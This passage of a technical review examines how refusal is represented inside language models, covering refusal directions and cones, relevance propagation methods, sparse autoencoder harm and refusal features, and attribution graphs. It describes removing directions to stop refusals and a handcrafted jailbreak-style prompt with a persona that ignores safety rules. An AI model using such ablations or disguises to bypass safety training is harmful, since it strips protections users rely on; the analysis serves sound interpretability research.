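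Ordinary training has a weaker tendency of this kind, since the objective doesn't favor changes that have no effect on the output. However, layers use the same weights for many purposes, so an update that helps along one direction can also shift activations along another, and nothing in the objective would undo that shift.

Another gap in the proof is that it assumes deleting v changes nothing if no suitable pair of contexts exists. In a finite set of prompts, there may be no two whose activations differ by an exact multiple of v, even if deleting v would change many answers. The theorem also assumes that training maximises the probability of correct outputs, which is true of the supervised version but not of DPO. Most large learned directions seem likely to do something useful, but this has to be tested for each one.

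### Large directions and important directions

Even a useful direction can have a large singular value but little effect on the answer, because the singular value σ measures only the gain. The effect also depends on how much activations vary along v and on how strongly later layers respond to what training adds along u.

The effective rank formula gives the share of variance correctly only if activations vary equally in all directions. For example, if the singular values are 5 and 2, and activations have a standard deviation of 1 along v₁ but 10 along v₂, the shift has a variance of 25 (5² × 1²) along u₁ and 400 (2² × 10²) along u₂. The "dominant" component, which has the larger singular value, then accounts for only 6% of the variance in the shift.

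Delisle and Tan found that a single direction accounted for 93% of the variance in layer 4 of Pythia-160M, a small open model, compared with about 4% in three untrained copies. In the trained model, the figure was only 6% after the final rescaling, so the direction's large size in the middle layers is a poor guide to its share in what the model uses to choose a word.

Salfati (2026), in *Variance Is Not Importance*, tested the role of later layers in GPT-2, where two of the 768 dimensions held 90% of the variance after an early layer. Keeping only the eight highest-variance directions in the middle layers preserved about 95% of the variance but raised perplexity from 47 to 3,441. Lower perplexity means the model predicts text better. Even with 256 directions and 99.9% of the variance, perplexity was 145. Salfati summarises this as importance = variance × sensitivity, where sensitivity is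 how much the output changes when a direction does. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) makes the same point about sparse autoencoders, whose training rewards them for reconstructing high-variance directions whether or not those directions affect behavior.

These results are about a model's activations in general, whereas Pan and colleagues decompose only what training changed. This helps because the largest patterns in a layer often have nothing to do with refusal. Maskey and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B five kinds of task, including translation and sentiment analysis, and found that the middle layers mainly grouped prompts by task. On a scale where 1 means perfectly separate clusters, the tasks scored 0.45 at layer 12, while refused and answered prompts within a task never scored above 0.17. Comparing a model's activations before and after training removes much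 of this task structure.

However, a large change made by safety training isn't necessarily specific to safety. In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) found the largest directions of the safety-training update to the weights of five Llama and Qwen models. They then trained the models further on either maths problems or harmful answers, keeping only the part of the new update that lay along those directions. This improved maths more than keeping randomly chosen directions did, but it also made the models' answers more harmful. They conclude that any training, not only safety training, has a strong effect along these directions.

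The differences between the top directions and random ones were sometimes small. On a harmfulness scale from 1 to 5, one comparison in Llama 3.2 1B gave 3.66 for the top directions and about 3.55 for random ones. The matching comparison in the smallest Qwen model gave 1.90 for the top directions and 1.92 and 1.83 for random ones. The study concerns weights, while Pan and colleagues study activations, so it doesn't directly contradict them. But it means that anyone who calls a direction a safety component because it ranks first needs to check that it has little effect on other abilities.

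Pan and colleagues made such a check. The supervised model's perplexity on ordinary answers rose from 6.59 to 7.04 when they removed L25-C1, and to 7.32 when they removed L14-C6 instead. Removing the smaller component did more damage to ordinary text, though the two are in different layers. To show that a dominant component also has the largest causal effect in its layer, a study would have to remove it and several smaller components from that layer, one at a time, and compare the change in refusals.

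### One refusal direction or several?

In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) argue that no single direction controls refusal. They searched for directions that control refusal using optimisation rather than by averaging activations. They required that adding more of a direction make refusal steadily more likely, and that removing it stop refusals without changing answers to harmless prompts.

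They found whole cones of such directions. A cone contains every combination

λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N, with no λ below zero

where the b's are perpendicular directions. In two dimensions this is the quarter of the plane between b₁ and b₂. Negative values of λ are excluded because they would work against refusal. Across Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models, they found cones with up to five dimensions. The weakest directions in a cone worked less well as the number of dimensions grew, especially in smaller models.

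A model can have a cone of refusal directions even if it has only one refusal mechanism. If a model refuses whenever one particular number is high enough, adding a vector at 45 degrees to that number's axis still raises the number by 71% of the vector's length, so many different vectors would cause refusals. Removing a direction is a stricter test, because removing one with a cosine similarity of only 0.45 to the axis leaves about 80% of the signal.

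Perpendicular directions may also affect each other, because later layers can compute one from the other. When Wollschläger and colleagues removed one of two perpendicular refusal directions, the other became weaker in later layers. They therefore introduced a stricter condition, representational independence, under which removing either direction leaves the activation's similarity to the other unchanged at every layer.

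Several directions came close enough to meeting this condition that they barely affected each other, though each new one affected refusal less. In Gemma 2 2B, removing four of them together reduced refusals more than removing the difference in means did. This is better evidence for separate mechanisms than the cones are. But Wollschläger and colleagues searched for every direction using the same target answers, which they had generated by intervening on the difference in means. They acknowledge that this may limit how distinct the mechanisms are.

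In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a difference-in-means direction for each of 11 categories of refusal, such as hate speech, requests beyond the model's abilities, and questions with missing information. In Gemma-2-9B, the similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were almost perpendicular.

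Yet adding any of the 11 directions had nearly the same effect. In Gemma, each made the model refuse at least 92% of harmful prompts and 93% of harmless ones. The refusals differed mainly in wording. A direction derived from questions about the model's feelings or body produced refusals that stressed it wasn't human, while one derived from unclear requests produced short expressions of confusion. The model refuses almost everything at these strengths, so smaller differences between the directions could be missed, but Joad and colleagues report the same pattern at lower strengths.

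Removing directions gave a different result. In Gemma, removing any single direction stopped at most 14.1% of refusals, but removing a direction from a mixture of all 11 categories stopped 81.1%. In Qwen-7B, removing single directions stopped between 0.9% and 73.5%, and removing the mixed one stopped 87.1%. These figures are hard to reconcile with the main text, which reports that removing the general safety direction made safety refusals collapse. In the table, removing that direction stopped only 1.8% of refusals in Gemma and 12.5% in Qwen.

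A shared component would explain why the mixture works better. Suppose each category's direction is the sum of a shared part and a specific part of equal length, with all the parts perpendicular. Any two directions then have a similarity of 0.5, about what Joad and colleagues measured. Each direction has a similarity of 0.71 with the shared part, but the average of all 11 has a similarity of 0.96 because the specific parts largely average out. Using sparse autoencoders, they also found a small core of features that recur across categories and many others that appear in only a few, which is consistent with this explanation.

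The most recent test, *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026), measures how many dimensions it takes to control refusal. Wang, Miehling and colleagues call a behavior t-dimensional if adding directions improves control up to t directions and no further. In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 3B, one direction was enough to control refusals of harmful requests. In Qwen, either of two directions worked, the difference in means or the leading direction from principal component analysis done after subtracting the mean difference. In Llama, the direction from principal component analysis didn't work well.

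When the models had a system prompt to refuse everything, even five directions couldn't reliably control the refusals. Removing the directions for harmful requests also had little effect on these refusals, so different computations can produce the same "I cannot assist" response.

The results contradict each other less than the titles suggest. One well-chosen direction can control most refusals of harmful requests in these models, but so can other directions, and a single direction doesn't describe everything the model computes about refusing. The forum post *Refusal Is Complicated As Hell* reports two almost perpendicular directions for two kinds of harm in models of about 9 billion parameters, but warns that geometrically distinct directions may not have distinct causes. Most of the evidence for several directions comes from models with at most 14 billion parameters. Larger models may have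 more room for separate mechanisms, as Wollschläger and colleagues' results for the Qwen family suggest.

### Where in the stack the separation appears

The choice of layer matters as well as the choice of direction. Wang, Ma and colleagues plotted sparse autoencoder features from Gemma-2-2B for safe and unsafe examples. The two groups overlapped almost completely in layers 0 to 6, began to separate in layers 7 to 14, and were nearly separate in layers 15 to 23. The overlap increased again in the last two layers, 24 and 25.

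In Llama 3.1 8B, Maskey and colleagues found the largest gaps between refused harmful prompts and answered harmless ones at layers 11 and 17 of 32, about a third and half of the way up. The clearest separation in Gemma starts more than halfway up. But Maskey and colleagues compared prompts by their position along one refusal direction, while Wang, Ma and colleagues compared safe and unsafe responses. A difference between responses may well appear later than a difference between prompts.

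The plots can also lose information, because they reduce thousands of features to two dimensions. Two groups that overlap on such a plot may be easy to separate along a third dimension. A probe, on the other hand, can separate groups by differences that are irrelevant to safety. In Maskey and colleagues' study, a probe at the first layer could already distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones that the model wrongly refused. The researchers suspect that it relied on wording, since the two kinds of prompt came from different datasets.

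Wang, Ma and colleagues also tested whether the layers with the clearest separation are the best place to intervene. They built safety directions from the features of chosen layers and used them as the starting point for safety training. Directions from layer 5, where the plot showed almost no separation, gave 95.4% safe answers, the same as layer 15, and layer 20 gave 96.2%. Combining layers 5, 10, 15 and 20 gave 96.8%, but using all 26 layers reduced the figure to 92.4%. Clear separation between safe and unsafe examples is therefore a reasonable guide to where to start looking for a component, but a poor guide to how much a layer contributes.

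## Tracing a direction back to earlier layers and to the prompt

When L25-C1, the dominant component in layer 25, has a large value on a harmful prompt, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) can trace that value to the words and earlier directions that produced it. LRP divides the value among its causes in a single backward pass, whereas removing each candidate in turn would take another run of the model every time. LRP originally measured how much each pixel contributed to an image classifier's prediction, according to *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019), which adapted it to transformers. Because the study scored only attention heads, it stopped the backward pass at their layer instead of continuing to the input words. Tracing one direction to an earlier one likewise involves stopping the pass at the earlier direction's layer.

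### Dividing an output among its inputs

LRP gives the output a relevance, usually equal to its value, and passes it back layer by layer. Its conservation rule keeps the total constant:

sum of relevance in layer l − 1 = sum of relevance in layer l

Each input receives relevance in proportion to what it contributed. Suppose a neuron has the inputs 3 and 2 and multiplies them by the weights 2 and −1:

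2×3 + (−1)×2 = 6 − 2 = 4

The inputs of 3 and 2 contributed 6 and −2 to the output of 4, so their shares are 6/4 (150%) and −2/4 (−50%). If the output has a relevance of 4, the inputs receive relevances of 6 and −2, which add up to 4. An input with negative relevance reduced the output. If an input feeds several neurons, its relevance is the sum of what it receives from each.

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) points out that in a purely linear network, these scores equal the effect of removing each input. Here, setting the input of 3 to zero lowers the output by 6, from 4 to −2.

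The division becomes unstable when contributions nearly cancel. If the input of 2 were 5.99 instead, the output would be 0.01 and the shares would be 600 and −599. The epsilon rule limits this by adding a small number ε to the denominator, with the same sign as the output:

R_i = Σ_j [ w_ij x_i / (z_j + ε · sign(z_j)) ] R_j

Here x_i is an input, w_ij is its weight in neuron j, z_j is the neuron's weighted sum, and R_j is the neuron's relevance. With ε = 0.1, the shares shrink to about 54.5 and −54.5. They add up to 0.09 instead of 1 because ε absorbs the other 91%. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues, 2024), the version of LRP that Pan and colleagues use, keeps ε much smaller than the output, so ε normally absorbs almost nothing.

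Constants absorb relevance too. If the neuron also adds a fixed 1 to its sum, its output is 5 and the constant's share is 1/5. Achtibat and colleagues count this relevance as preserved, although no input receives it.

### Attention and normalisation

A neuron's nonlinear function has one input and one output, so all the relevance passes through it. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) notes that early versions of LRP for transformers nevertheless left out the MLP blocks.

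Attention is harder to trace because it multiplies the attention weights by the content that the head copies, and both depend on the prompt. *XAI for Transformers* (2022) identified attention heads and normalisation as the main causes of unreliable explanations. Its solution, CP-LRP, treats the attention weights as constants and sends all relevance through the content.

AttnLRP assigns relevance to both the content at a token and the attention weight on that token. Suppose a head attends to "bleach" with a weight of 0.5 and "ammonia" with a weight of 0.25, and the content at these tokens has the values 8 and 4. The head's output is 0.5×8 + 0.25×4 = 5, so "bleach" accounts for 80% of it. AttnLRP splits this 80% equally, giving 40% to the content at "bleach" and 40% to the attention weight on it.

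The weight's relevance continues back through the softmax, the function that converts raw attention scores into positive weights that sum to 1. Even if every score is zero, the softmax gives each of N positions a weight of 1/N, so part of its output doesn't depend on the prompt. Achtibat and colleagues approximate the function by a straight line at the current scores, which gives

R(score i) = score_i × [ R(weight i) − weight_i × Σ_j R(weight j) ]

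A constant term absorbs the rest of the relevance. Each attention score is the product of a query from the position that attends and a key from the position it attends to. The rule splits the score's relevance equally between the query and the key. At the last position of a prompt, part of the relevance for a refusal therefore goes to the template marker at that position instead of the harmful word.

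Normalisation, the rescaling of the stream before each layer processes it, needs its own relevance rule. Doubling the stream leaves the rescaled version unchanged, so a linear approximation at the current values assigns over 99% of the relevance to its constant term. Achtibat and colleagues instead expand the function around zero, which lets them treat the scale factor as fixed and pass relevance through unchanged.

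Conservation can still fail at the positional encoding, which gives the model information about word order. *Revisiting LRP* points out that earlier versions of LRP for transformers ignored this encoding and so lost the relevance that belongs to a word's position.

AttnLRP did well in tests that replace a prompt's tokens in order of relevance. If a method ranks tokens well, replacing the most relevant ones should quickly lower the model's confidence, and replacing the least relevant ones should hardly change it. On next-word prediction with Llama 2 7B, AttnLRP scored 10.93 on the gap between these two effects, compared with 7.85 for CP-LRP and 0.18 for multiplying each input by its gradient.

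### Relevance and the effect of removal

Removing an input and measuring the change in the output is a more direct test of its importance, and AttnLRP agrees with it less well. You and colleagues give a simple example. The product of 2, 3 and 4 is 24 in whatever order a computer multiplies them, but the equal split makes relevance depend on the order:

| Order of multiplication | Relevance of 2 | Relevance of 3 | Relevance of 4 |
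|---|---|---|---|
| (2×3)×4 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| 2×(3×4) | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Effect of setting the input to zero | 24 | 24 | 24 |

AttnLRP can give different scores to two networks that compute the same function. A test confirmed this with two small attention networks that classify handwritten digits. The networks had the same weights but multiplied their matrices in a different order. AttnLRP's scores for the two networks correlated at 0.79, and in each network the scores had close to zero correlation with the effect of removing each pixel.

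These networks had no softmax, so You and colleagues also tested BERT, an older language model that reads text in both directions. On one set of short film reviews, the correlation between a method's scores and the effect of removing each word was 0.22 for AttnLRP and 0.52 for CP-LRP. On longer reviews the two were almost equal, at 0.25 and 0.26. Most of the improvement on the short reviews came from the middle and later layers, where the straight-line approximation of the softmax seems to cause the most error. If several attention scores are large but similar, their weights are nearly equal, even though removing one input could change the result a lot.

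The result makes it risky to read a relevance score from a middle layer of Llama as the size of a causal effect, even though BERT isn't a chat model and masking words can produce unnatural inputs. A score of 0.5 means the chosen rules assigned half the value to a component, and other reasonable rules could assign it less.

*DePass*, by Hong, Jiang and colleagues, works forwards instead. It splits the stream into parts that add up to the whole, then carries each part through the model with the attention weights and neuron activations held fixed. They tested the method on tokens, model components and subspaces, so it could also trace a refusal direction. Holding the attention weights fixed avoids the softmax problem, but the method then can't explain why a head attended to a particular word. Other researchers use gradients to trace refusals to sparse autoencoder features.

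### Starting from a direction

Pan and colleagues extended LRP so that it can start from any set of directions instead of an output word. They call this partial layer-wise relevance propagation, and apply it to the ranked directions from their comparison of the model before and after safety training:

1. Run the model on a prompt and project the activation x at the chosen layer onto the chosen directions v₁, v₂, ….
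2. Take the squared length of the projection, (v₁·x)² + (v₂·x)² + …, as the starting relevance. If the activation measures 3 along one direction and 2 along another, the relevance is 9 + 4 = 13.
3. Pass this relevance backwards, using the epsilon rule for the projection and AttnLRP's rules for the layers.
4. To score the words of the prompt, continue to the embeddings and add up the relevance of all the numbers in each token's embedding.
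5. To score directions in an earlier layer, stop at that layer. Write its activation as a weighted sum of its k largest directions plus an error, and divide the relevance between the weights and the error.
6. Drop the error's share, rescale the remaining scores, and average them over the training prompts.

The squared length is the same for v and −v. This is useful because the decomposition that ranks the directions can't distinguish the two, and Pan and colleagues observe that some directions flip between layers. But squaring also gives values of 3 and −3 along L25-C1 the same relevance, even if one goes with refusal and the other with compliance.

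The last step, rescaling, can make a weak connection look strong. Suppose L20-C1 starts with a relevance of 10, of which L19-C1 receives 1.5, L19-C2 receives 0.5, and the error receives 8. After rescaling, L19-C1 appears to account for 75% of L20-C1's relevance, although it received only 15%. This could matter a lot in practice because the directions describe what safety training changed, while most of an activation concerns other things, such as the prompt's topic and grammar. If L20-C1 depends on that other information, its relevance goes to the error. Reporting the error's share next to the rescaled scores would show how much they leave out.

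### Inheritance between neighbouring layers

In most layers of Llama 3.1 8B, Pan and colleagues found that a direction received most of its relevance from its counterpart in the previous layer. For example, L20-C1 received most of its relevance from L19-C1. In early layers, directions received relevance from several directions in the previous layer. Pan and colleagues conclude that safety features develop gradually and stabilize in the early layers, after which the model mainly retains and strengthens the dominant direction. After layer 15, this retention was stronger and the singular values of the major directions kept increasing.

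However, a transformer copies the stream from one layer to the next by default. For any direction v in layer 20:

v·x₂₀ = v·x₁₉ + v·Attention₂₀ + v·MLP₂₀

Only the last two terms are new. *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (2026) uses this sum to study each layer's attention and MLP contributions separately. If the stream at layer 19 has a value of 10 along v and layer 20 adds 1, LRP assigns 10/11, or 91%, to the stream from layer 19, regardless of what v represents.

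L19-C1 and L20-C1 are separate vectors, so copying can connect them only to the extent that they point the same way. If they were nearly perpendicular, strong inheritance would be evidence of new computation. A fair test would report the similarity between the two directions and trace the copied term separately from the attention and MLP terms. It would also trace directions unrelated to safety. If inheritance is just as strong for these, the link from L19-C1 to L20-C1 shows only that the residual stream preserved its contents.

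Inheritance from L19-C1 also doesn't identify the layer that produced the signal. If a head at layer 12 wrote a signal that every later layer copied, inheritance scores would be high at each step from layer 13 to layer 25. To find the head, a researcher would have to assign relevance to what each component wrote rather than to the accumulated stream.

The mixing in early layers is harder to explain by copying, although copying happens there too. Early layers may combine several signals into one. The fitted directions may also be unreliable. If training added no directions in the first ten layers, as Pan and colleagues believe, the directions fitted there have little to do with safety training, and relevance could spread across them for no interesting reason. Most of the development Pan and colleagues describe would then have to take place between about layers 10 and 15.

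The baseline for copying also depends on the model's design. In an ordinary transformer, as *Multi-Head Attention Residuals* (2026) explains, layer 30 can't pick out the output of layer 3 from the sum. Its information has to survive every addition in between. A newer design, called attention residuals, lets each layer weight the earlier outputs separately. *Depth Memory* (2026) gives the input to layer l as

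a_l = α_l,0 v₀ + α_l,1 v₁ + … + α_l,l−1 v_l−1

where v₀ is the embedding, the other v's are the outputs of earlier layers, and the α's are weights that sum to 1. Such a model could give the previous layer almost no weight, so strong inheritance between neighbours would be more informative than it is in Llama.

### What the directions in layer 14 respond to

To interpret individual directions, Pan and colleagues traced several of them to the words of a handcrafted prompt. The prompt is a request for a fictional study of how online communities promote divisive ideologies, with instructions to adopt a persona that ignores safety rules and to begin the answer agreeably. For each direction, the table shows the most relevant tokens, the tokens from an older method called the logit lens, and the direction's relevance to L25-C1.

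| Direction | Most relevant tokens | Logit lens tokens | Relevance to L25-C1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L14-C1 | "divisive", "ideologies", "PT", "not" | "study", "happy", "PT", "analysis" | 0.517 |
| L14-C2 | "Imagine", "fictional", "hypothetical" | "safety", "help", "happy", "divisive" | −0.108 |
| L14-C5 | "Chat", "G", "PT" | "PT", a full stop, an apostrophe, a space | 0.094 |
| L14-C6 | "happy", "help", "Imagine" | "obey", "Start", "how", "Chat" | 0.086 |
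| L15-C1 | "PT", "divisive", "ideologies", "safety" | "study", "experi", "hypothetical", "happy" | 0.582 |

Pan and colleagues conclude that L14-C1 mainly responds to harmful subjects and L14-C2 to a hypothetical tone. L14-C5 responds to mentions of ChatGPT, which are common in role-playing requests, and L14-C6 to an agreeable opening combined with an imagined scenario. Separating the directions seems to help distinguish these triggers. When Pan and colleagues applied LRP to the whole of layer 14, the top tokens were "hypothetical", "divisive", "Imagine" and "promotes", a mix of the harmful subject and the fictional setting.

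The dominant direction in layer 14 contributes far more to L25-C1 than the smaller ones do. The four layer-14 scores add up to 0.589, so if the rescaled scores sum to 1, the other directions in the layer account for about 0.41. It isn't entirely clear which prompts the scores describe, because the table presents them with the handcrafted prompt, but the method as defined averages such scores over all the training prompts.

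Pan and colleagues take the negative score of L14-C2 to mean that a fictional setting makes refusal less likely. This is plausible, but because the starting relevance is a square, the score shows only that L14-C2 made L25-C1's value smaller in magnitude. Whether that weakens refusal depends on the sign of the value in refused prompts. The sign can't be assumed, because in another experiment they report fewer refusals as the projection onto the dominant component increased. Removing L14-C2 alone and checking both L25-C1 and the model's answer would test their interpretation.

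A single handcrafted prompt is weak evidence for what a direction means. The prompt contains a harmful subject, a persona, a fictional setting and a dictated opening, and people can usually think of a theme that connects three or four tokens. The fragment "PT", from ChatGPT, is also among the top tokens for L14-C1 and L15-C1, which doesn't fit well with a direction for harmful subjects. Pan and colleagues saw similar patterns in other layers near layer 14, but neighbouring layers share most of their contents.

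New prompts would test the labels better. If the labels are correct, a harmless request for a children's story that contains "Imagine" and "fictional" should activate L14-C2 but not L14-C1. A harmful request without a fictional framing should do the reverse.

### Comparison with the logit lens

The logit lens multiplies a direction by the matrix that the model uses to score its next token. The result shows which tokens the direction would make more likely if it reached the output unchanged. The method is quick and needs no backward pass, but it does not show which words activated the direction, as relevance does.

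Achtibat and colleagues used both approaches on a neuron in layer 17 of Phi-1.5, a small language model. The sentences that activated it most were about cold weather, and AttnLRP highlighted words such as "coldest", "freezing" and "winter". The vector that the neuron adds to the stream promoted "freezing", "Arctic" and "skiing". Both approaches therefore linked the neuron to cold, and an intervention supported this reading. The model originally used "Arctic" to complete a sentence about where ice bears live. After the researchers switched this neuron off and amplified another that responded to sweets, the model placed the bears in a candy store.

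The logit lens tokens are much harder to interpret for Pan and colleagues' directions. They argue that the method works only if a direction resembles the vectors for words in the vocabulary, and these directions may not. They also apply it to the v's, which the learned change reads. The u's, which the change adds to the stream, would be a more natural choice.

All the logit lens tokens in the table also occur in the prompt. A normal logit lens ranks the whole vocabulary, so Pan and colleagues may have used a restricted version. Their comparison still shows that relevance gives more readable labels on this prompt. To show that these labels are also more accurate, the researchers would have to use them to predict what happens when a direction is absent.

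### Removing L14-C6

The token reading suggested that L14-C6 recognises requests that place something harmful in an imagined scenario and ask for a positive response. These were one kind of disguised request in the safety training data. Pan and colleagues tested this reading by removing L14-C6 while the supervised model was generating its output. The model lost its ability to refuse these requests but continued to refuse the other kinds of disguised request.

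This is much stronger evidence than the tokens alone, because the interpretation led to a specific prediction that came true. General damage to the model should have affected the other families too. L14-C6 is therefore selective, at least in this model and on these prompts.

The family may also have been the easiest to disrupt. Even after the model was trained on 80 examples of each disguise, 12% of this family's test requests got past it, compared with at most 3% for three other kinds. If the model refused this family by a smaller margin, any removal that slightly weakened refusal could affect it first. Removing other layer-14 directions, such as L14-C5, one at a time would show whether the effect is specific to L14-C6.

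A small margin would also explain why a direction with a relevance of only 0.086 can determine whether the model refuses. Suppose the model refuses when L25-C1 is at least 10, and its value on some prompt is 10.5. Losing 8.6% of that value reduces it to about 9.6, so the model no longer refuses. L14-C6 might also act through other directions. Wollschläger and colleagues showed that perpendicular directions can depend on each other, so removing L14-C6 may have changed more than one signal in the later layers. Measuring L25-C1 and the other late directions before and after the removal would help distinguish these explanations.

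## Separating features for particular harms from features for refusal in general

Removing L14-C6 stopped Llama's refusals for only one kind of disguised request, so at least some of the components behind a refusal are selective. Sparse autoencoder features help researchers study such components because they can label each feature from many texts instead of a few words in one prompt. Three groups have used learned features to study what contributes to a refusal signal. Using different methods and mostly different models, all three found features for particular harms, such as fraud or weapons, that strengthen a more general refusal signal.

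### Following the gradient back to layer 5

In *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal*, Lee, Breck and Arditi looked for early features in Gemma-2-2B that would strengthen its refusal direction. They measured refusal by m, the projection of the stream onto the refusal direction at layer 15 and the last token of the prompt. They then calculated the gradient of m at layer 5, which gives the change in m for a small change in each number of the earlier stream. A feature with the decoder vector d gets this score:

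score(d) = Σ_t g_t · d,  where g_t = ∂m / ∂x₅,t

Here x₅,t is the stream at layer 5 and token t, and the sum runs over the tokens of the prompt. If g_t · d is 0.5 at some token, adding 2 units of the feature there raises m by about 1. The layers in between are nonlinear, so the estimate becomes less accurate for larger additions.

The researchers wrote three harmless prompts they expected to be near the border between refusal and compliance, and Gemma answered all of them. One was "Develop a strategy for hugging a person". The top feature for this prompt was for sexual content, followed by features for sexual violence and domination. The features with the most negative scores included ones for social gestures, farewells and greetings, which fit an innocent reading of the prompt.

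Lee and colleagues then added one feature at a time to the tokens of the prompt and changed nothing while Gemma wrote its answer. Gemma had written a cheerful guide to hugging when no feature was added, but with the sexual-content feature it responded to the same prompt by refusing to generate sexually explicit content. Adding an infectious-disease feature to a prompt about a laboratory experiment with bacteria led to a refusal that mentioned a dangerous pathogen, and adding a scam feature to a prompt about getting paid by a client made Gemma refuse to help scam people.

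These features can therefore cause refusals of borderline prompts, but the method doesn't explain any refusal that Gemma produces by itself. The score ignores how active a feature is, so the sexual-content feature could rank first on the hugging prompt even if it were inactive. To explain an actual refusal, one would multiply g_t · d by the feature's activation, which gives inactive features a score of zero. Lee and colleagues cite earlier work that uses this product, but they suspect that gradients carry little information on prompts the model already refuses. If three harm features are active and any one would be enough for a strong refusal signal, a small change in one hardly affects the signal, so all three get low scores.

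The themes of the refusals are weaker evidence than they seem. A reader of the study's online version objected that models appear to decide to refuse before they write a justification. Adding the plain refusal direction also produced refusals that fit the topic, warning of illness for the bacteria prompt and fraud for the payment prompt. The measured effect on m is more convincing, because the top features for the hugging prompt raised m more than randomly chosen features did.

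Three handcrafted prompts are a small sample, and Lee and colleagues say they chose layer 5 arbitrarily. They also note that summing the gradient over all tokens may hide which words mattered.

### Features common to every harm

Yeo and colleagues searched all layers of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, and they started from requests that the models refuse. In each layer they first kept the few features most similar to the refusal direction. They then ranked these candidates by attribution patching, which estimates the effect of replacing a feature's activation a with another value a′:

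effect ≈ (a′ − a) × average gradient between a and a′

The method takes the gradient of the difference in probability between a compliant first word and "I". It averages this gradient over several points between a and a′ because the effect may not change linearly between them. The final set contains the 20 features with the largest effects. In Gemma, neither step worked well by itself.

To separate particular harms from refusal in general, Yeo and colleagues made one set of features for each of seven categories of harmful request, including fraud, physical harm and adult content. They kept only those of the question set's 11 categories where the refusal rate was above 80%. Seven features appeared in all seven sets for Gemma, and ten did for Llama. Many of these shared features had labels about caution, approval or compliance.

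That leaves 13 features per category in Gemma and 10 in Llama, which Yeo and colleagues call specific. The name is a little misleading, since a feature counts as specific if it's missing from even one category. Some, with labels such as "violence", "legal terminology" and "consequences", appeared in several categories. Yeo and colleagues suggest there may be a longer chain, in which harm leads to a judgment about legality, then to one about consequences, and then to refusal.

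Interfering with the common features weakened refusal more than interfering with the specific ones, even for the category that the specific features came from. In Llama, the specific features had little effect by themselves. They may still matter, because the researchers held the other group of features at its original values during this test. If harm features, such as one for fraud, work mainly by activating common refusal features, holding those refusal features fixed would block their main route to the output and produce a weak result like the one in Llama.

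### Do the harm features drive the refusal features?

A second experiment left the common features free to respond. Yeo and colleagues reversed the effect of the specific (harm) features and measured how much activation the common (refusal) features lost:

suppression rate = (activation before − activation after) / activation before

They measured it at the template tokens after the request, where the refusal features were most active. As a control, they did the same with random feature sets 100 times as large. The table shows averages over the seven categories.

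| Model | Features reversed | Suppression rate of refusal features | Drop in probability of "I" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Harm features | 0.48 | 0.71 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Random features | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Harm features | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Random features | 0.19 | 0.04 |

A rate of 0.48 means that the refusal features lost about half their activation. It doesn't measure the change in how often the model refuses, or the share of the refusal signal that normally comes from harm features. That share could be smaller, because reversing a feature does more than remove its contribution. The random features also had a noticeable effect in Llama, which suggests that part of the 0.51 comes from general disruption.

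The last column shows that the refusal features don't fully explain refusal. They lost about the same share of their activation in both models, but the probability of "I" fell much more in Gemma. Llama may also refuse through mechanisms outside this small set of features.

The random features are also a weak control, because Yeo and colleagues chose the harm features for their similarity to the refusal direction. That similarity averaged 0.19, compared with 0.23 for the refusal features. Reversing a harm feature therefore adds a small component opposite to the refusal direction to the residual stream, which can affect later refusal features without any computation about harm. A fairer control would use features that are unrelated to harm but equally similar to the refusal direction. The results are good evidence that the harm features affect the refusal signal, but weaker evidence that they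 do so because they represent particular harms.

The pre-selection also has a drawback, since it excludes any harm feature whose vector doesn't resemble the refusal direction. Lee and colleagues' gradient method could find such a feature. Yeo and colleagues also used dictionaries trained on the models before chat training. For Gemma, these rebuilt the refusal direction with a cosine similarity of 0.86, which rose to 0.98 after they trained the dictionaries further on chats.

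Disguised requests offer another way to separate the two groups of features, because a disguise may weaken one more than the other. Yeo and colleagues took disguised harmful requests that the models answered and compared them with plain rewordings that the models refused. In Llama, the refusal features were 40% less active on the disguised version, but the harm features were only 10% less active. In Gemma, the figures were 73% and 49%. On disguised requests that the models still refused, the refusal features were only 10% less active in Llama and 18% less active in Gemma. So Llama seems to have still represented most of the harm in the disguised requests it answered, while in Gemma the disguise weakened both signals.

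*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), a study of a defence for chat models, also found refusal features on the template tokens. In one example with a Gemma 2 model, refusal-related features in layers 18 to 24 were almost inactive while the model continued a harmful answer. When the researchers inserted the marker that normally opens the model's turn, they became strongly active on it. In this example, harmful text strongly activated the refusal features only at a position where the model would normally start an answer.

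### Attribution graphs

Both methods above begin with a refusal direction that the researchers have already calculated. Lindsey and colleagues instead traced the first word of Claude 3.5 Haiku's refusals through all the active features they could find. The result is an attribution graph, a diagram for one prompt in which the nodes are features, words of the prompt and possible output words, and the edges are the contributions of one node to another. To build one, researchers follow these steps:

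1. Replace the neurons of each MLP with transcoder features, and add an error node for the part of the MLP's output that the features fail to reproduce.
2. Fix the attention patterns and the scale factors of the normalisation at their values on this prompt. Everything between one feature and the next is then linear.
3. Calculate the contribution of each source s to each target t.
4. Start from the output word, drop nodes and edges with little influence, and group features with related meanings by hand.
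5. Inhibit some of these groups in the original model and check whether the other groups and the output change as the graph predicts.

*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which applies the method to Gemma-3-4B, gives the formula for the third step:

A(s→t) = a_s × w(s→t)

Here a_s is the source's activation and w(s→t) is the strength of its connection to the target. That strength depends on what the source writes, how the fixed layers pass it on, and what the target responds to. A source with an activation of 4 and a connection of 0.5 contributes 2 to the target. Because step 2 makes the connections linear, these contributions add up to the target's total input, apart from constants. Unlike in the gradient method, an inactive feature contributes nothing.

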